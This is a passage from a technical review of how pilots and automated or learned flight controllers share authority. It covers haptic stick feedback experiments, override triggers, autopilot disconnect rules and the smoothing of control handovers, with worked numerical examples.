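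Two accidents motivated much of this research. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, a sensor failure removed an Airbus A330's stall protection, and the pilots pulled back and stalled the aircraft, wrongly believing it was flying too fast. On AirAsia Flight 8501 in 2014, an Airbus A320 lost most of its protections and its autopilot, and nine seconds passed before a pilot made a correction, by which time the aircraft had banked to 54°. Van Baelen and colleagues think the lack of feedback through the stick may have contributed to both crashes. Both crashes had other causes too, and neither shows that a motor on the stick would have prevented it.

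### How stiffness sets authority

Suppose a spring centres the stick with a stiffness of 2 newton-metres per radian (a radian is about 57°). Holding the stick 0.2 radians to the left then takes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 N·m. Now suppose the automation wants the stick 0.1 radians to the right, which is −0.1, and its motor acts like a second spring pulling towards that position. If the second spring's stiffness is k_g, the torque the pilot needs to hold the stick at position x is

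T = 2x + k_g(x + 0.1)

At x = 0.2, the pilot needs a torque of 0.4 + 0.3k_g N·m, where k_g is the guidance stiffness. That is 0.7 N·m when k_g is 1 and 3.4 N·m when it is 10. The automation has the same target in both cases, but the pilot needs nearly five times as much torque to override it at the higher stiffness.

| Guidance stiffness (N·m/rad) | Torque to hold the stick at 0.2 | Stick position if the pilot applies only 0.4 N·m | Stick position if she lets go |
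|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 N·m | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 N·m | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 3.4 N·m | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The third column shows what happens to a pilot who pushes as hard as she would with no guidance. At a stiffness of 10, the stick ends up on the automation's side of centre. Solving the equation for x shows why:

x = [2/(2 + k_g)] × (T/2) + [k_g/(2 + k_g)] × (−0.1)

Without guidance, the stick would go to T/2, so T/2 serves as the pilot's command. The stick position then follows the same blending formula as before, with α = k_g/(2 + k_g). The automation's share, α, is 1/3 at a stiffness of k_g = 1 and 5/6 at k_g = 10.

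Unlike a blend in software, this one lets the pilot change the outcome by pushing harder. She can also tense her arm. If her arm acts like a third spring pulling towards 0.2, with stiffness k_p, the stick settles at

x = (0.2k_p − 0.1k_g)/(k_p + 2 + k_g)

With a guidance stiffness of 10, the stick is at −0.04 when the pilot's arm is relaxed (k_p = 2) and at 0.13 when it is tense (k_p = 40). The designer sets the automation's stiffness, but the pilot adjusts her own from moment to moment, so the software doesn't have to estimate how sure she is.

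Haptic sharing doesn't solve the mast problem, because equal pushes to the left and right leave the stick in the middle if it comes to rest. But the pilot can feel the opposing push and either overpower it or go along with it. A later section covers the instability that opposing forces can cause.

A motor can do gentler things than pull the stick to a new position. It can stiffen the stick in only one direction, which makes a dangerous input harder but doesn't move a centred stick. It can also vibrate the stick, which warns the pilot without pushing it in any direction. With vibration alone, the computers still do the arbitration, and the pilot only learns about it.

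### Feeling the edge of the envelope

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have run a series of flight-simulator experiments in which pilots feel, through forces on the stick, how close the aircraft is to its limits of speed, load factor and angle of attack. The flight envelope protections are conventional rather than learned, so the experiments are evidence about how pilots respond to forces on a stick, but not about how well pilots work with a learned controller.

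In the 2016 experiment, Ellerbroek and colleagues had seven Airbus A330 pilots fly a simulated A320 through windshear, a sudden change of wind that can drive an aircraft into the ground. To escape it, a pilot has to climb as steeply as possible without stalling. The stick stiffened as the aircraft neared the stall, then began to shake. With this feedback, the pilots stayed closer to the required angle of attack, especially in a backup control mode without stall protection. They often pulled harder against the stiffer stick, so they seem to have used the force mainly to judge where the limit was.

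In a second scenario, ice built up on the wings and brought the stall limit closer. The differences were statistically significant but formed no clear pattern. One of the test statistics was about 8,697, which is possible only if the analysis counted thousands of moments from the same few flights as separate observations. With that many observations, almost any difference would be significant. The windshear result may have the same weakness.

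A larger experiment found much less. Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, tested a richer design on eleven professional pilots with an average of 4,100 hours on Airbus aircraft. It gave these cues:

- **A tick** of 10 newtons, lasting a tenth of a second, when the aircraft left its safe envelope. Moving this stick normally takes about 1 newton per degree.
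- **Growing stiffness** between the safe envelope and the actual limit.
- **A stick shaker** at low speed.
- **A shift in the stick's resting position** when the aircraft needed a correction, such as lowering the nose to regain speed.

One pilot's recording shows the system working as intended. He pulled back until he felt the tick, eased off slightly, then pulled harder as the stick stiffened. When the shaker started, he pushed forward until it stopped, then pulled back again, holding the aircraft near its limit by feel. Another pilot held the stick fully back through every warning because he considered the windshear more urgent than the stall.

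Overall, the feedback did not significantly change how much height the pilots lost, how closely they followed the approach path, or their workload. Results varied more between pilots than between flights with and without the feedback. One safety measure, the time spent inside the safe envelope, did show a significant effect that depended on the control mode. But the paper's results and discussion sections describe that effect in opposite directions, so it is hard to draw a conclusion from it. Faults in the simulated control system also caused oscillations in some flights.

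The pilots liked the system despite the lack of measurable benefit. Nine of the eleven gave it the highest possible rating for windshear, and some asked why it wasn't already in service. Van Baelen and colleagues suggest that no benefit may have been measured because there were few participants, they flew in different ways, and trained pilots tend to stay away from the limits. Another possibility is that the feedback feels more helpful than it is.

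### Vibration or guidance

The next design used only vibration, because the pilots had particularly liked the tick and a stick that only vibrates would be easier to fit to existing aircraft. The vibration had a sawtooth shape, with a sharper push one way than the other, so that pilots could feel which way to move the stick. The tick repeated every second while the aircraft was outside its safe envelope and grew stronger as the aircraft went further out.

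Twenty-four private pilots each flew four windshear escapes with the vibration and four without. They lost an average of 286 metres with it and 294 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone improved so much with practice that any effect of the vibration would have been hard to see. Pilots who had the vibration first seemed to improve faster after their first run, but statistical tests did not confirm this.

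The third design dropped vibration in favour of guidance. The stick stiffened against inputs that would take the aircraft past a limit, and it moved towards the position that would bring the aircraft back. *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection* compares 36 private pilots in three groups, who had guidance, vibration or neither. Van Baelen and colleagues give the height lost on the first run:

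| Feedback | Mean height lost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 394 m | 194 m |
| Vibration | 400 m | 106 m |
| Guidance | 316 m | 108 m |

The 78-metre advantage of guidance over no feedback could be due to chance, because each group had about a dozen pilots and their results varied widely. The results were stronger on a safety measure that combined how far and how long the angle of attack exceeded its limit. On the first run, the guidance group did significantly better than the vibration group, but its advantage over the group with no feedback was not significant (p = 0.1). The evidence that guidance helps in a first emergency therefore comes largely from comparing it with vibration, which may have distracted pilots who had never felt it in an emergency. After a few runs, the pilots without feedback flew about as safely as the others.

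All three groups then flew four more runs without feedback. The guidance group got worse, and its pilots said they were missing information. Van Baelen and colleagues recommend vibration for training and guidance for normal operation, provided it is always available.

That condition is hard to meet. The forces depend on the same kinds of sensors as the protections, and on Flight 447 a sensor failure removed the stall protection. A pilot who relied on a guiding stick could lose that guidance in the emergency it was meant for. The pilots in these experiments also knew that the feedback had gone, whereas pilots in a real failure might take the lack of force as a sign that all was well.

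### Does it teach pilots anything?

The two Delft accounts disagree somewhat about training. *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection* reports that pilots with vibration learned faster than pilots with no feedback and calls the hypothesis confirmed. The later overview by Van Baelen and colleagues says only that vibration might speed up learning. Every run used the same windshear, so neither account shows that pilots learned anything they could use in a different emergency.

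Guidance forces may still be useful in training. Fabbroni, Geluardi and Pollini (2017), in *Design of a Haptic Helicopter Trainer for Inexperienced Pilots*, found that beginners who trained with forces on the stick later controlled a simulated helicopter better than those who used an automated trainer and those in a control group.

This seems to contradict the Delft result, but the difference may come from how the forces are withdrawn. D'Intino, Olivari and colleagues, in *Haptic Assistance for Helicopter Control based on Pilot Intent Estimation*, describe an experiment that compared constant forces with forces that gradually gave the trainee more authority. Both groups learned faster than people without help, but the group with varying forces performed best after training. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to lowering k_g as the trainee improves. The Delft pilots instead went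 from full guidance to none between one run and the next.

### Forces whose reason is unclear

A push on the stick shows which way the automation is guiding the pilot, but not why. In the 2019 icing scenario, ice made the wings stall at a smaller angle of attack, so the stick began giving warnings at speeds the pilots' display showed as safe. The display had no indicator for angle of attack. Pilots reported feeling less in control with the feedback on, and some said they had fought it.

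In *Supplementing Haptic Feedback Through the Visual Display of Flight Envelope Boundaries* (2020), de Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues in the Delft group added a piston-like symbol beside each limit on the display. As the stick grew stiffer, the matching piston grew thicker, so a pilot who felt resistance could see whether speed, bank, load factor or angle of attack was the cause.

Fifteen professional Airbus pilots and one simulator instructor flew six approaches with the old display and six with the new one. The stick forces were on throughout, so the experiment tested only the display. The new display made no significant difference to performance or workload. During the approach, pilots spent significantly less time beyond the bank and speed limits with the new display, but in windshear the time beyond the angle-of-attack limit did not change significantly. Twelve of the sixteen preferred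 the new display, and on balance they thought it helped them understand the forces.

Two pilots stalled and crashed in windshear, both while using the new display. One said he had followed its angle-of-attack indicator instead of the standard escape procedure. De Rooij and colleagues had both pilots repeat the flight and left the crashes out of the main results. Two crashes are too few to show that the display was at fault, but excluding them may make it look safer than it was.

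The force would be harder to explain with a learned controller. A display can show the name and value of an angle-of-attack limit. There may be no such reason to show when a neural network steers left of a tree, although the display could at least show the path it is steering towards.

### Inferring where the pilot wants to go

To guide a pilot along a route, the automation needs information about which route she intends to take. D'Intino and colleagues mention a haptic lane-keeping system for cars that sometimes opposed drivers' steering because they took curves differently from its planned path. They also describe a system that learned each operator's preferred movements from demonstrations. It reduced such conflicts but worked poorly in situations the operator hadn't demonstrated.

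A pilot's intent is hard to infer in a helicopter because the aircraft is unstable and moving it in one direction disturbs it in others. Many of the pilot's stick movements are corrections that reveal nothing about the destination. D'Intino, Pollini and Bülthoff (2020), in *A 2-DoF Helicopter Haptic Support System based on Pilot Intent Estimation*, trained a neural network on manoeuvres flown by an expert pilot to infer the intended movement. The stick then pushed the user along the inferred path. People with minimal training flew forward, sideways and diagonal movements in a simulator and performed better with the forces than without them.

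Of these studies, this one is the closest match to a learned controller that pushes on a pilot's stick. However, the network learned to recognise the pilot's intention, and the researchers designed the force feedback separately. The training data came from an expert, so the network might misread a beginner's inputs, which can look quite different.

A companion study by D'Intino and colleagues does the same job without a neural network, and it shows the steps more clearly:

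1. The system runs two models of the helicopter. One responds only to forward and backward stick movements, the other only to sideways ones. The model that better predicts the helicopter's actual motion gets the higher probability.
2. If either probability rises above 0.55, the system takes that as the intended direction. Otherwise it assumes the pilot wants to hover.
3. It calculates the path an expert would have flown with the same intention, treating the beginner as an expert who corrects errors half as strongly.
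4. The motor pushes the stick as an expert would to follow that path.

Thirteen people with a few hours of simulator training followed a grey sphere that moved forward for 40 seconds, paused, and then moved sideways for 40 seconds. When the controller pushed on the stick, they followed the sphere significantly more closely and moved the stick significantly less. An experienced helicopter pilot also did better with the added forces, which did not seem to hinder him.

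The task suited the system because the sphere moved only in the two directions the system could recognise. This is again a short list of goals, and the stick would have pushed a pilot who wanted to fly diagonally towards one axis or the other. The measure of effort was also limited, because it recorded how far the stick moved, not how hard the pilot pushed. Someone straining against the motor could have registered as making little effort.

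### Switching the guidance off

A learned system can also be wrong about its surroundings. Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026) address this in *SPIRIT* by removing the guidance force when the system's perception is uncertain. Their robot is an arm on a cable-suspended platform that steadies itself with propellers. The operator controls it with a second arm on the ground, which passes forces back to their hand.

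A neural network compares the robot's 3D sensor data with a digital model of the site to work out where objects such as pipes and valves are. The guidance then pulls the robot's arm towards the target with a force that grows with distance, like the spring in the earlier calculation. Alongside each position, the system estimates how uncertain it is, as a set of variances. It adds these up and compares the total with a threshold:

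α = 0.5 if total variance ≤ threshold, otherwise 0

When the system is confident, the robot's arm receives an equal blend of the operator's force and the guidance force, so the controller's share, α, is 0.5. (The paper uses α for the human's share.) When the system isn't confident, α falls to 0 and the operator works alone, still feeling forces from the robot. A headset shows the current level of authority and confidence, and the operator can change the authority with a foot pedal.

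Lee and colleagues tested the system in a user study with fifteen people and in mock industrial tasks, such as moving an inspection robot between pipes and closing a valve. They report that the system improved performance and that operators could still complete tasks when the network's perception failed.

The threshold comes from data recorded under normal working conditions, so the guidance should switch off when something looks unusual. It doesn't protect against a network that is wrong with high confidence. It also doesn't check whether the operator wants what the network has found, so the system could locate a valve perfectly and pull the operator towards it when she wanted the one beside it. And because the guidance's share drops from one half to zero, an operator leaning against it could feel the resistance vanish and lurch. The operator in this study controlled only an arm on a self-steadying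 platform, where a small lurch may be tolerable, but the same lurch by a pilot would change the aircraft's path.

### Too strong, too weak, or no motor

Guidance stiffness is difficult to choose. If it is too high, the pilot needs a lot of strength to resist a mistaken push. In the earlier example, a stiffness of 10 requires the pilot to apply 3.4 N·m for as long as the disagreement lasts. If the stiffness is too low, the pilot may not notice the push. In the study by de Rooij and colleagues, pilots generally didn't notice the shifts in the stick's resting position unless they were paying attention to them. One pilot attributed this to flying with his fingertips.

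Even a cue of reasonable strength becomes a nuisance if it comes too early. That study started bank warnings at 15°, instead of the 33° at which Airbus's own protection starts, because pilots would otherwise rarely have reached the limit. Four pilots wanted the tick removed, complaining about the strict bank limits and about ticks when they extended the flaps. They accepted that the tick could be a good way to get attention if the limits were realistic.

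A sudden force could also startle a pilot. Van Baelen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments provide little evidence about this, because participants had felt every cue beforehand and knew an emergency might be coming.

A pilot can overpower a strong force on the stick only if they are strong enough, have a hand on the stick and realise that the force is mistaken. This weakens the usual defence of strong forces, which is that the pilot can always override them, as with the Boeing 777's soft limits. Low stiffness seems the safer starting point for a learned controller, because its errors are harder to predict. The pilot could then overpower mistaken forces with little effort, but could also more easily ignore helpful ones.

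A more basic obstacle is that many aircraft have no motor on the stick. Van Baelen and colleagues explain that when fly-by-wire airliners appeared in the 1980s and 1990s, motorised sticks were bulky and had problems with weight, power and stability. Modern ones are smaller and lighter, and reliable enough to reconsider. Replacing the sticks in existing aircraft would still be a large job, so the Delft group tried vibration alone. Vibration would suit a system that warns of limits, but it can't guide a pilot along a path, and it leaves the arbitration to software.

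### Sharing the wheel or taking turns

It might be simpler for the automation to give up control when a pilot disagrees with it. The best direct comparison among these studies comes from driving. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers overtake slower traffic in a simulator at a fixed 50 km/h, using two kinds of steering help. The automation was conventional and followed a recorded path. In every assisted run, that path led towards a motorcyclist without warning, so the driver had to step in to avoid a crash.

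With haptic sharing, the driver and the automation both turned the wheel throughout. With traded control, the automation gave up all authority once the driver applied more than 0.2 N·m of torque, and gradually took it back after the torque had stayed below that level for a second.

In the stick example, the pilot who wants 0.2 radians would pass the same 0.2 N·m threshold almost immediately under traded control. The motor would switch off, and she would need only the 0.4 N·m that the centring spring requires. Under haptic sharing she would need 0.7 or 3.4 N·m, and would have to keep applying it. Traded control therefore lets the pilot override the automation with less force, but she loses whatever it was getting right and can no longer feel which way it would move the stick.

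The more drivers' steering torques conflicted with the automation, the less they felt understood by it. They also said that resistance to their inputs, a lack of safety and a mismatch of intentions made them feel less in control, while gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go made them feel more in control. George and colleagues conclude that designers should let drivers intervene effortlessly, which favours low stiffness or a quick release. The link between conflict and feeling misunderstood is only a correlation, and a near miss with a motorcycle could have caused both.

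The study doesn't settle which arrangement is better, even for cars. George and colleagues deliberately used simple versions of both, with no warnings or requests to take over, and they treat their findings as preliminary because the drivers were all young people from one university community. In an older tracking experiment that D'Intino and colleagues describe, full automation gave better results than haptic help until the system failed. Afterwards, people who had used haptic help returned to their earlier level of performance, but people who had relied on the automation did not. The Delft pilots who lost their guidance got worse, so staying active on the stick doesn't always prevent dependence. The outcome may depend on whether the forces had helped pilots with a task they already knew how to do or had substituted for a skill they had not yet learned.

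## How can the pilot override the controller and hand control back?

An override takes authority away from the controller at once, whereas the controller keeps acting if the pilot only resists a blended command or a motorised stick. The pilot might trigger an override by pressing a button, pushing hard on the stick or just touching it, or the system might transfer control after the pilot's and controller's commands have disagreed for long enough.

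### Four triggers

A disconnect button is the least ambiguous way to override the controller. In its guidance *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration says that pilots should be able to find the button without looking and press it without changing their grip. Pilots still sometimes press it by accident, which SKYbrary's *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect* (2025) lists among the causes of unintended disconnections. In an experiment by Eraslan and colleagues, described below, people who were waiting for a sound pressed the button about a second after hearing it, and an airliner on approach covers about 70 metres in that time. A pilot who wrongly believes the autopilot is already off, as happened on a Saab 2000 in 2014, also has no reason to press the button.

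A force threshold makes use of instinct, since an alarmed pilot pulls on the stick anyway, but the right force is hard to choose. The FAA gives 25 pounds (111 newtons) as a suitable level for some aircraft outside the approach phase, and says that bumping the column while getting into the seat should not disconnect the autopilot. In the driving study by George and colleagues, the threshold was 0.2 N·m, or about 1 newton at the rim of an ordinary steering wheel, which a resting hand could exceed. With a high threshold, a pilot can push hard and believe she is flying while the autopilot is still engaged.

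A threshold on stick deflection involves the same compromise. By default, the pilot takes control from PX4's automatic modes by moving the stick more than about 30% of its travel.

Letting any pilot input override the controller adds almost no delay. Reddy and colleagues' quadrotor worked this way. But if touching the controls takes authority and letting go returns it, the pilot has no way to command "do nothing". A drone pilot who centres the sticks to stop the drone would instead hand it back to the controller. Reddy and colleagues had to add a "do nothing" key in Lunar Lander.

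The last trigger is sustained disagreement between the pilot's and controller's commands. In the descent example from the first section, the commands differ by 0.6 metres per second vertically and 0.4 sideways, or 0.72 overall. If the rule transfers control after the difference has exceeded 0.5 metres per second for one second, the pilot waits a second for full control. This delay matters little at 0.4 metres per second, but at 10 metres per second the drone travels 10 metres before the transfer. A pilot who corrects in half-second jabs would never trigger it. The rule would also transfer control to a pilot who is content to watch with the stick centred whenever the controller made a large manoeuvre.

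This trigger also works poorly for some learned controllers. Backman and colleagues' landing controller stops a drone by cancelling the pilot's command, so a large disagreement can mean that the controller is working as intended.

### What the rules require of an autopilot

The US rule for transport aeroplanes is *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a nearly identical rule on its page *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*. Both require a quick disconnect control on each pilot's wheel or stick, and a visual and audible warning when the autopilot disconnects. A system that blends pilot and controller inputs would not meet the first paragraph of either rule if the pilot had no way to switch the blending off.

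EASA defines an override as an action to prevent, oppose or alter what the system is doing without first disengaging it, so pressing the disconnect button doesn't count. When a crew applies an override force, the autopilot must not create a "potential hazard" under the US rule or an "unsafe condition" under the European rule. Neither rule requires the autopilot to disengage. The US rule for large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot.

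The FAA guidance accepts two designs for aeroplanes. In one, the autopilot disconnects when the pilot applies a significant force. In the other, it stays engaged, provided this creates no hazard even if the pilot suddenly lets go.

Autopilots that disconnect under force and those that don't can both cause trouble through the trim, a slow adjustment that holds the nose up or down so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling. If a pilot pulls back gently, below the disconnect threshold, the automatic trim may gradually move nose-down to cancel the pull. If the autopilot then disconnects, the aircraft is left trimmed to dive. The 2014 guidance included a warning about this only for autopilots that disconnect under force.

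AAIB's *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO* (2024) records how Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch and regulators have argued about this since the Saab incident. In 2016 the AAIB asked regulators to accept only autopilots that disconnect under significant force and whose trim doesn't oppose the crew. The FAA replied that autopilots on modern fly-by-wire aircraft already disconnect this way, but that the change might not be feasible on older designs. It knew of no transport aircraft other than the Saab 2000 that lacked all three usual safeguards: disconnection under force, disconnection when the pilot uses the trim switch, and a cut-out that detects the pilot opposing the trim.

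EASA amended its guidance to say that the trim should not oppose the crew in a way that causes unacceptable motion, but it let manufacturers deal with the problem through an alert and a crew procedure. The AAIB rated this "not adequate" because the incident had shown that alerts and procedures don't overcome a pilot's instinctive reactions. In June 2024 the FAA said it had adopted the AAIB's recommendation in the final version of its revised guidance. The edition now in force is the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014).

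The AAIB has the better argument, and it applies even more strongly to a learned controller. A crew procedure works only if the pilot recognises the situation, and people have not had decades to learn how learned controllers misbehave, as they have with conventional autopilots.

### Two pilots, two sidesticks

Airliners also need a rule for combining two pilots' inputs. The captain and first officer of an Airbus each have a sidestick, and the two sticks don't move together. The computers add the two deflections and cap the total at the full travel of one stick. If one pilot pulls fully back and the other pushes fully forward, the inputs cancel. If each makes the correct half-stick correction, the aircraft receives a full-stick command, whereas averaging would keep it at half. Lights and a voice saying "dual input" warn the pilots when both are using their sticks.

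Either pilot can take priority by holding down a button on their stick, which cancels the other stick. If the pilot holds the button for about 40 seconds, the other stick stays off even after the button is released, until someone presses either button again. If both pilots press, the last one to do so takes priority, so neither can lock the other out permanently. The same button disconnects the autopilot.

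With a learned controller, the designer can give the priority button to the human alone. Schaff and Walter's controller adds a correction to the pilot's command, much as an Airbus combines the inputs of its two pilots. A priority button would remove that correction, and how smoothly control passed to the pilot would depend on how large the correction was at that moment.

### The jump at the switch

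Suppose a learned controller has full control of a drone and is tilting it 15° to the right. The pilot sees a cable on that side, commands 15° to the left and overrides. The applied command jumps by 30°. In general

jump = change in α × difference between u_h and u_r

so if the drone had been flying on an equal blend, the jump would have been 15°.

The system can remove the jump by fading from one command to the other. With a linear fade over one second, the applied tilt passes through level after half a second and reaches the pilot's 15° left at the end. A tilt of 15° accelerates a drone sideways at about 2.6 metres per second squared. If the drone starts with no sideways speed and tilts instantly, an immediate switch puts it 1.3 metres to the left after one second. With the fade, it is 0.4 metres to the right, closer to the cable than when the pilot took over.

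Another method keeps the difference as an offset. At the moment of override, the system calculates b = u_r − u_h, which is 30° here, and then applies

u = u_h + b

while shrinking b to zero. The applied command starts where the controller left it, so nothing jumps. If the pilot holds the stick still and b shrinks linearly over one second, the drone follows the same path as with the fade. The two methods differ when she moves the stick again. If she adds another 5° to the left halfway through, the fade at first applies half of it, while the offset method applies it all. The disadvantage is that until b reaches zero, centring the stick doesn't level the drone.

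A motorised stick can follow the controller's command, so that its position already matches that command when the pilot takes hold. With an ordinary stick, the system could wait for the pilot to match the controller's command before transferring control. That might work for a planned handover, but a pilot who overrides the controller usually wants a different command.

A jump is not always a fault. The US rule defines a transient as a disturbance "not consistent with response to flightcrew inputs or environmental conditions", so a sharp left turn in response to a pilot's sharp left command does not count as one. But if the controller was holding the 15° tilt against a steady wind and the pilot pressed the disconnect button with the stick centred, the drone would snap level and drift downwind, which she did not command. A fade suits that case, while a deliberate opposing command should take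 effect almost at once.

In normal conditions, the rules allow disconnection to cause only a minor transient, which crews can handle easily. In rare conditions or after a failure, they allow a significant transient, which may cause non-fatal injuries but must not require exceptional skill or strength to recover from. PX4 largely avoids the centred-stick problem by switching to position mode after an override, so the drone doesn't drift.

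### What the controller remembers

The control command can also jump when the pilot hands control back, because the controller's memory may be out of date. Suppose a conventional autopilot adds 0.5° of bank per second for each metre the aircraft is off its path. The pilot overrides it and flies 4 metres to the left of the path for ten seconds. If the autopilot keeps adding bank during the override, it accumulates 0.5 × 4 × 10 = 20° to the right and applies it as soon as the pilot lets go. Engineers call this windup, and prevent it by freezing or resetting the sum while the pilot is flying.

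The remedy is less clear for a neural network with a memory, such as Backman and colleagues' controller, which uses its memory of earlier steps to infer which platform the pilot wants. Suppose the pilot overrides such a controller near platform A because someone is standing there, flies to platform B and hands back control. If the memory was frozen during the override, it still indicates A. If the designer resets it, the controller loses the evidence that the pilot flew to B. If the memory keeps updating, it includes that evidence, but the controller may never have been trained on periods when its own commands had no effect.

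The most promising option is probably to keep the network's memory running, give the network the applied command as an input, and include overrides in its training. Backman and colleagues' drone always flew at the average of the two commands, so their study didn't test this.

The pilot also needs a clear way to hand control back. In George and colleagues' traded steering, the car began to take over again after the driver's torque had stayed low for one second, so a driver who relaxed to look at something could return control by accident. The FAA guidance instead describes engaging the autopilot with a single switch action, a clear sign that it is on, and no perceptible jolt. In its example, the autopilot starts by levelling the wings and holding the current heading. A learned controller could likewise hold the current path until it had evidence of the pilot's new goal.

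### Timing the transfer by the remaining control margin

An autopilot that disconnects by itself has to choose when. Eraslan and colleagues base the timing on how much control the aircraft has left. For each control surface, the margin is

c = 1 − |u|/u_max

where u is the current command and u_max the most the surface can deliver. If the elevator's limit is 3 units and the autopilot is using 2.4, the margin is 0.2. At zero, the surface has nothing left to give.

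In the first of the two designs, the autopilot flies until something fails, and then the pilot takes over. The trigger is an unusual rate of change in the margin, rather than a low margin. In the main experiment, the typical rate was 0.028 with a standard deviation of 0.038. The trigger fires when the smoothed rate is more than three standard deviations from typical, either above 0.142 or below −0.086.

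The experiment used a laptop and a joystick. Fifteen people, one of them a professional pilot, had to keep a dot representing the aircraft's nose inside a moving circle. The autopilot did this until a simulated failure made the aircraft more sluggish and added a delay of 0.2 seconds. A sound then signaled the participant to take over.

| Sound played | Tracking error | Rise in error around the failure |
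|---|---|---|
| At the moment of failure | 354 | 82 |
| 1.1 s later, when the margin trigger fired | 348 | 26 |
| 5.5 s later | 383 | 216 |
| Never (autopilot alone, simulated) | 478 | not reported |

People did much better than the failing autopilot. Tracking errors did not differ significantly between the immediate and margin-based signals. Eraslan and colleagues put more weight on the last column, which they use to measure how smooth the transfer was. This measure compares the ten seconds before the failure with the ten seconds after it, regardless of when the transfer happened. In the late condition, the failing autopilot flew for 6.6 of the ten seconds after the failure, so the measure partly reflects the autopilot's errors. In a milder failure, tested with only three participants, the measure was nearly the same for all three timings (between 196 and 209).

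The participants never had to watch the margin, because the sound signaled when to act. The experiment therefore supports a short delay after a severe failure, but not the idea that pilots can time a takeover from the margin. It also can't show whether the margin was a better trigger than a fixed delay of about a second. A large margin isn't always a good sign, either. The failing autopilot had the largest margin because it wasn't using the controls enough.

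### Adjusting the autopilot instead of replacing it

In Eraslan and colleagues' second design, the pilot never touches the flight controls. This design uses the adaptive autopilot, which adjusts its own gains. Neither design's autopilot contains a neural network or was trained on data.

The pilot uses a lever to set a number, μ, that keeps the autopilot away from the limits of its controls. When the autopilot's desired command u_a is beyond a soft limit L, it applies

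u = (u_a + μL)/(1 + μ)

This is a weighted average of the autopilot's command and the soft limit. Suppose the hard limit is 3, the soft limit is 2.25 and the autopilot's command is 4.25. With μ at 1, the formula gives 3.25, so the surface hits its hard limit. With μ at 3 it gives 2.75, and with μ at 19 it gives 2.35. A higher μ leaves more control for the next emergency, but the aircraft follows its planned path less closely.

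Ten people from the first experiment used the lever to set μ during a simulated F-16 flight with two failures. The first failure cut the controls to 20% of their normal effectiveness, and the second cut them to 15%. On a scale where 1 is the desired margin, the aircraft scored 1.16 with people setting μ, 0.81 with the same kind of autopilot and μ fixed at 50, and 0.92 with an ordinary adaptive autopilot. The aircraft also followed its path better with a person at the lever.

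This is weak evidence that the task needed a person. The lever only went up to 20, so no participant could choose the setting used by the autopilot with μ fixed at 50. Coloured lines on the screen showed how severe each failure was, and during training the experimenters told participants the best setting for each single failure. A short program with the same information might have done as well. The design also lets the pilot estimate how effective the controls still are, and this estimate improved the results further. In the experiment, software supplied it, with a deliberate error of 0.2.

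### When does an override pay?

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, treat taking over as a decision with a price. Either the human or the automation has control at any moment. Let D be how much lower future costs would be if the human took control now. A takeover costs the human h, for the effort of switching attention. If the automation takes part in the handover, that costs a further a. The human can also act alone at a cost of h, but then gets control only with probability p. Compared with leaving the automation in control, the expected cost is

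- h − pD if the human overrides alone
- h + a − D if both agree to hand over

Banik and Hovakimyan's drone example uses h = 0.3 and a = 0.2. (These numbers and D are all multiplied by the square of the drone's distance from its target state, which is left out here for simplicity.) If p is 0.7, the automation should stay in control until D reaches 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The human should override alone when D is between 0.43 and 0.67, and both should agree to a handover above that. An override by the human alone can be the best choice only if

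p ≥ h/(h + a)

which is 0.6 here. Below that, an agreed handover is the better way to transfer control, once D exceeds h + a = 0.5.

The published rule goes wrong when p is below the threshold. At p = 0.4, it calls for an agreed handover once D exceeds a/(1 − p), or 0.33. At D = 0.4, the team would lose 0.5 to avoid losing 0.4. The proof compares the agreed handover with an override but not with leaving the automation in control.

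Banik and Hovakimyan also define p in two ways. In the paper on authority switching, p is the probability that the human will exercise the override. In a companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), it is the probability that an attempted override succeeds. The equations fit the second meaning better, because the human incurs h whether or not control switches. The difference matters in practice because pilots who rarely try to override may need an alert, whereas an aircraft in which override attempts often fail has a defect.

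The drone test simulated a quadrotor moving vertically to a target height. A control formula stood in for the human, correcting errors faster than the automation's formula but at greater cost. The simulated human's p was 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 near the end.

| Rule | Total cost | Average switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human always | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
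| Automation always | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human when error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

The cost was 6% lower under the new rule than with the human always in control, and 11% lower than with the automation always in control. The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which contradict its table. In the companion paper's car-steering simulation, the advantage over constant human control was only about 1%.

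Switching whenever the error is large, shown in the last row, is what many designers would try first, yet it did worse than never switching. But the whole test lasted only three seconds, in 30 steps of a tenth of a second. The participants in Eraslan and colleagues' experiment took about a second to press a button, so a real pilot could hardly make 1.8 well-timed switches in that time. The framework gives a clear way to think about the penalty for switching, but these results are not evidence of how people would perform.

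### Should a controller act on a predicted override?

Outside a simulation, the system has to estimate p. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest updating it at every step while the automation has control:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the human overrides, otherwise 0)

With λ = 0.9 and ten steps a second, an estimate of 0.5 falls to 0.30 after half a second without an override. It falls by the same amount whether the pilot has no objection or isn't watching.

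If the estimate is low, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the operator. A mistaken alert is a nuisance but doesn't reduce the pilot's authority. If the estimate is high, the controller could prepare for a smooth transfer, for example by moving a motorised stick to match its current command. Handing over control before the pilot asks is riskier, because she may not be ready.

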